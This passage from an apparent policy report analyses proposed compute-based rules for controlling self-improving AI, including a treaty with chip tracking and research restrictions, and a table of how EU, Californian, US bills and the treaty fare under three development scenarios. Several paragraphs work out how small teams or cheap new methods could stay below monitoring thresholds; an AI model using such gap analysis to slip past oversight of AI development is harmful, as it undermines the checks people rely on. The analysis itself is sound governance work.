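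These limits are very low. A training run at the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million, and one at the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP costs about $22,000. The ban would therefore have stopped Kimi K2.5 as well as GPT-5. To enforce it, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A small group running 16 H100s at 25% utilisation could secretly reach the monitoring threshold in about a month, but would need eight years to reach the ban's threshold.

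The treaty's most unusual provision would restrict research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues accept that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on compute can't last without them. If efficiency triples every year, inspectors must monitor clusters a third of the size each year to prevent the same capability, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. A single invention can also remove years of safety margin at once. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A different kind of AI might also need far less compute from the start.

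Governments would enforce the research limits by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers, gathering intelligence and checking that monitored training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but think a race to superintelligence is a greater risk to freedom because it might leave one to ten people in control.

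The treaty would need almost every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would give China about six months to catch up, and that if both stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, another country would catch up in a couple of years. They admitted that governments did not yet have the political will.

The agreement's timing condition is at least as serious. The agreement was meant to stop AI development before AI could automate much of it. After that point, inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models, which is more intrusive than watching training runs. By late 2026 AI was already doing a substantial part of research at the leading companies, and anyone could download models a few months behind theirs.

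### Three futures for the same rules

How well these rules work depends on what self-improvement turns out to require. The next table assumes that each proposal becomes law as described.

| Rule | A few giant training runs | Many small teams using open-weight models | A cheap new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Californian thresholds | Cover the developers | Miss almost all the teams | Miss it |
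| Chip export controls | Slow foreign rivals | Have little effect | Have almost none |
| MONITOR Act | Controls releases, but not private use | Can stop an American model before its release | Probably misses it |
| SAFE AI Act | Covers private use too | Can slow the American models the teams build on | Helps if a regulated company finds it first |
| Proposed treaty | Bans the runs | Limits retraining, and restricts research on scaffolds only if its terms cover it | Depends on the research restrictions |

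Almost any rule based on compute would work well for giant training runs, because the developers need data centres that are hard to hide and chips from a few suppliers. Governments could therefore find most of the three to eight organisations that could probably sustain an attempt at self-improving AI with today's methods. American law alone would not cover a Chinese national project, and export controls could only slow it down.

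The thresholds would hardly affect **small teams that build on open-weight models**. Spending $1 million on retraining Kimi K2.5 would add about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Even including the original training, the total would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. The treaty would forbid that much retraining, but a team that only improved its scaffold would do no training.

The best time to intervene is before a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. An American licence could allow intervention at that point for American models, but not for Moonshot's. If a seller limited the use of a closed model, small teams would mostly switch to another. Rules that slow the leading developers would also slow the small teams that depend on their models, but wouldn't prevent the misuse of models that people already have.

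**A new method that needs little compute** would get around most of the rules. Byrnes's upper estimate for training such an AI, about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, is less than a hundredth of the European threshold. The treaty would require approval for the run, but anyone could finish it in about six months on the 16 H100s they could keep unmonitored. If training took two weeks on ten H100s, as Byrnes expects, it would use about 3 × 10^21 FLOP at 25% utilisation and need no approval.

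The race model gives its worst results for a cheap method, which would make money less important and let many more teams compete. In the model, with 10,000 teams that know nothing about each other's strength, *μ* = 1 and an enmity of only 0.1, each team would choose a safety level of 0.001. Real developers would surely take more care than that, if only to make their systems work, but a rival could gain much more by neglecting safety than it could in a race between data centres.

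Restricting research before the discovery could still help, but it would be difficult because the person who finds the method might be a neuroscientist running small experiments rather than one of the AI researchers governments had thought to interview. After publication, tens of thousands of people might be able to use the method. If a large company's agents found it first, however, government evaluators inside the company might learn of it while it was still secret, and the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order before anyone else knew what to build.
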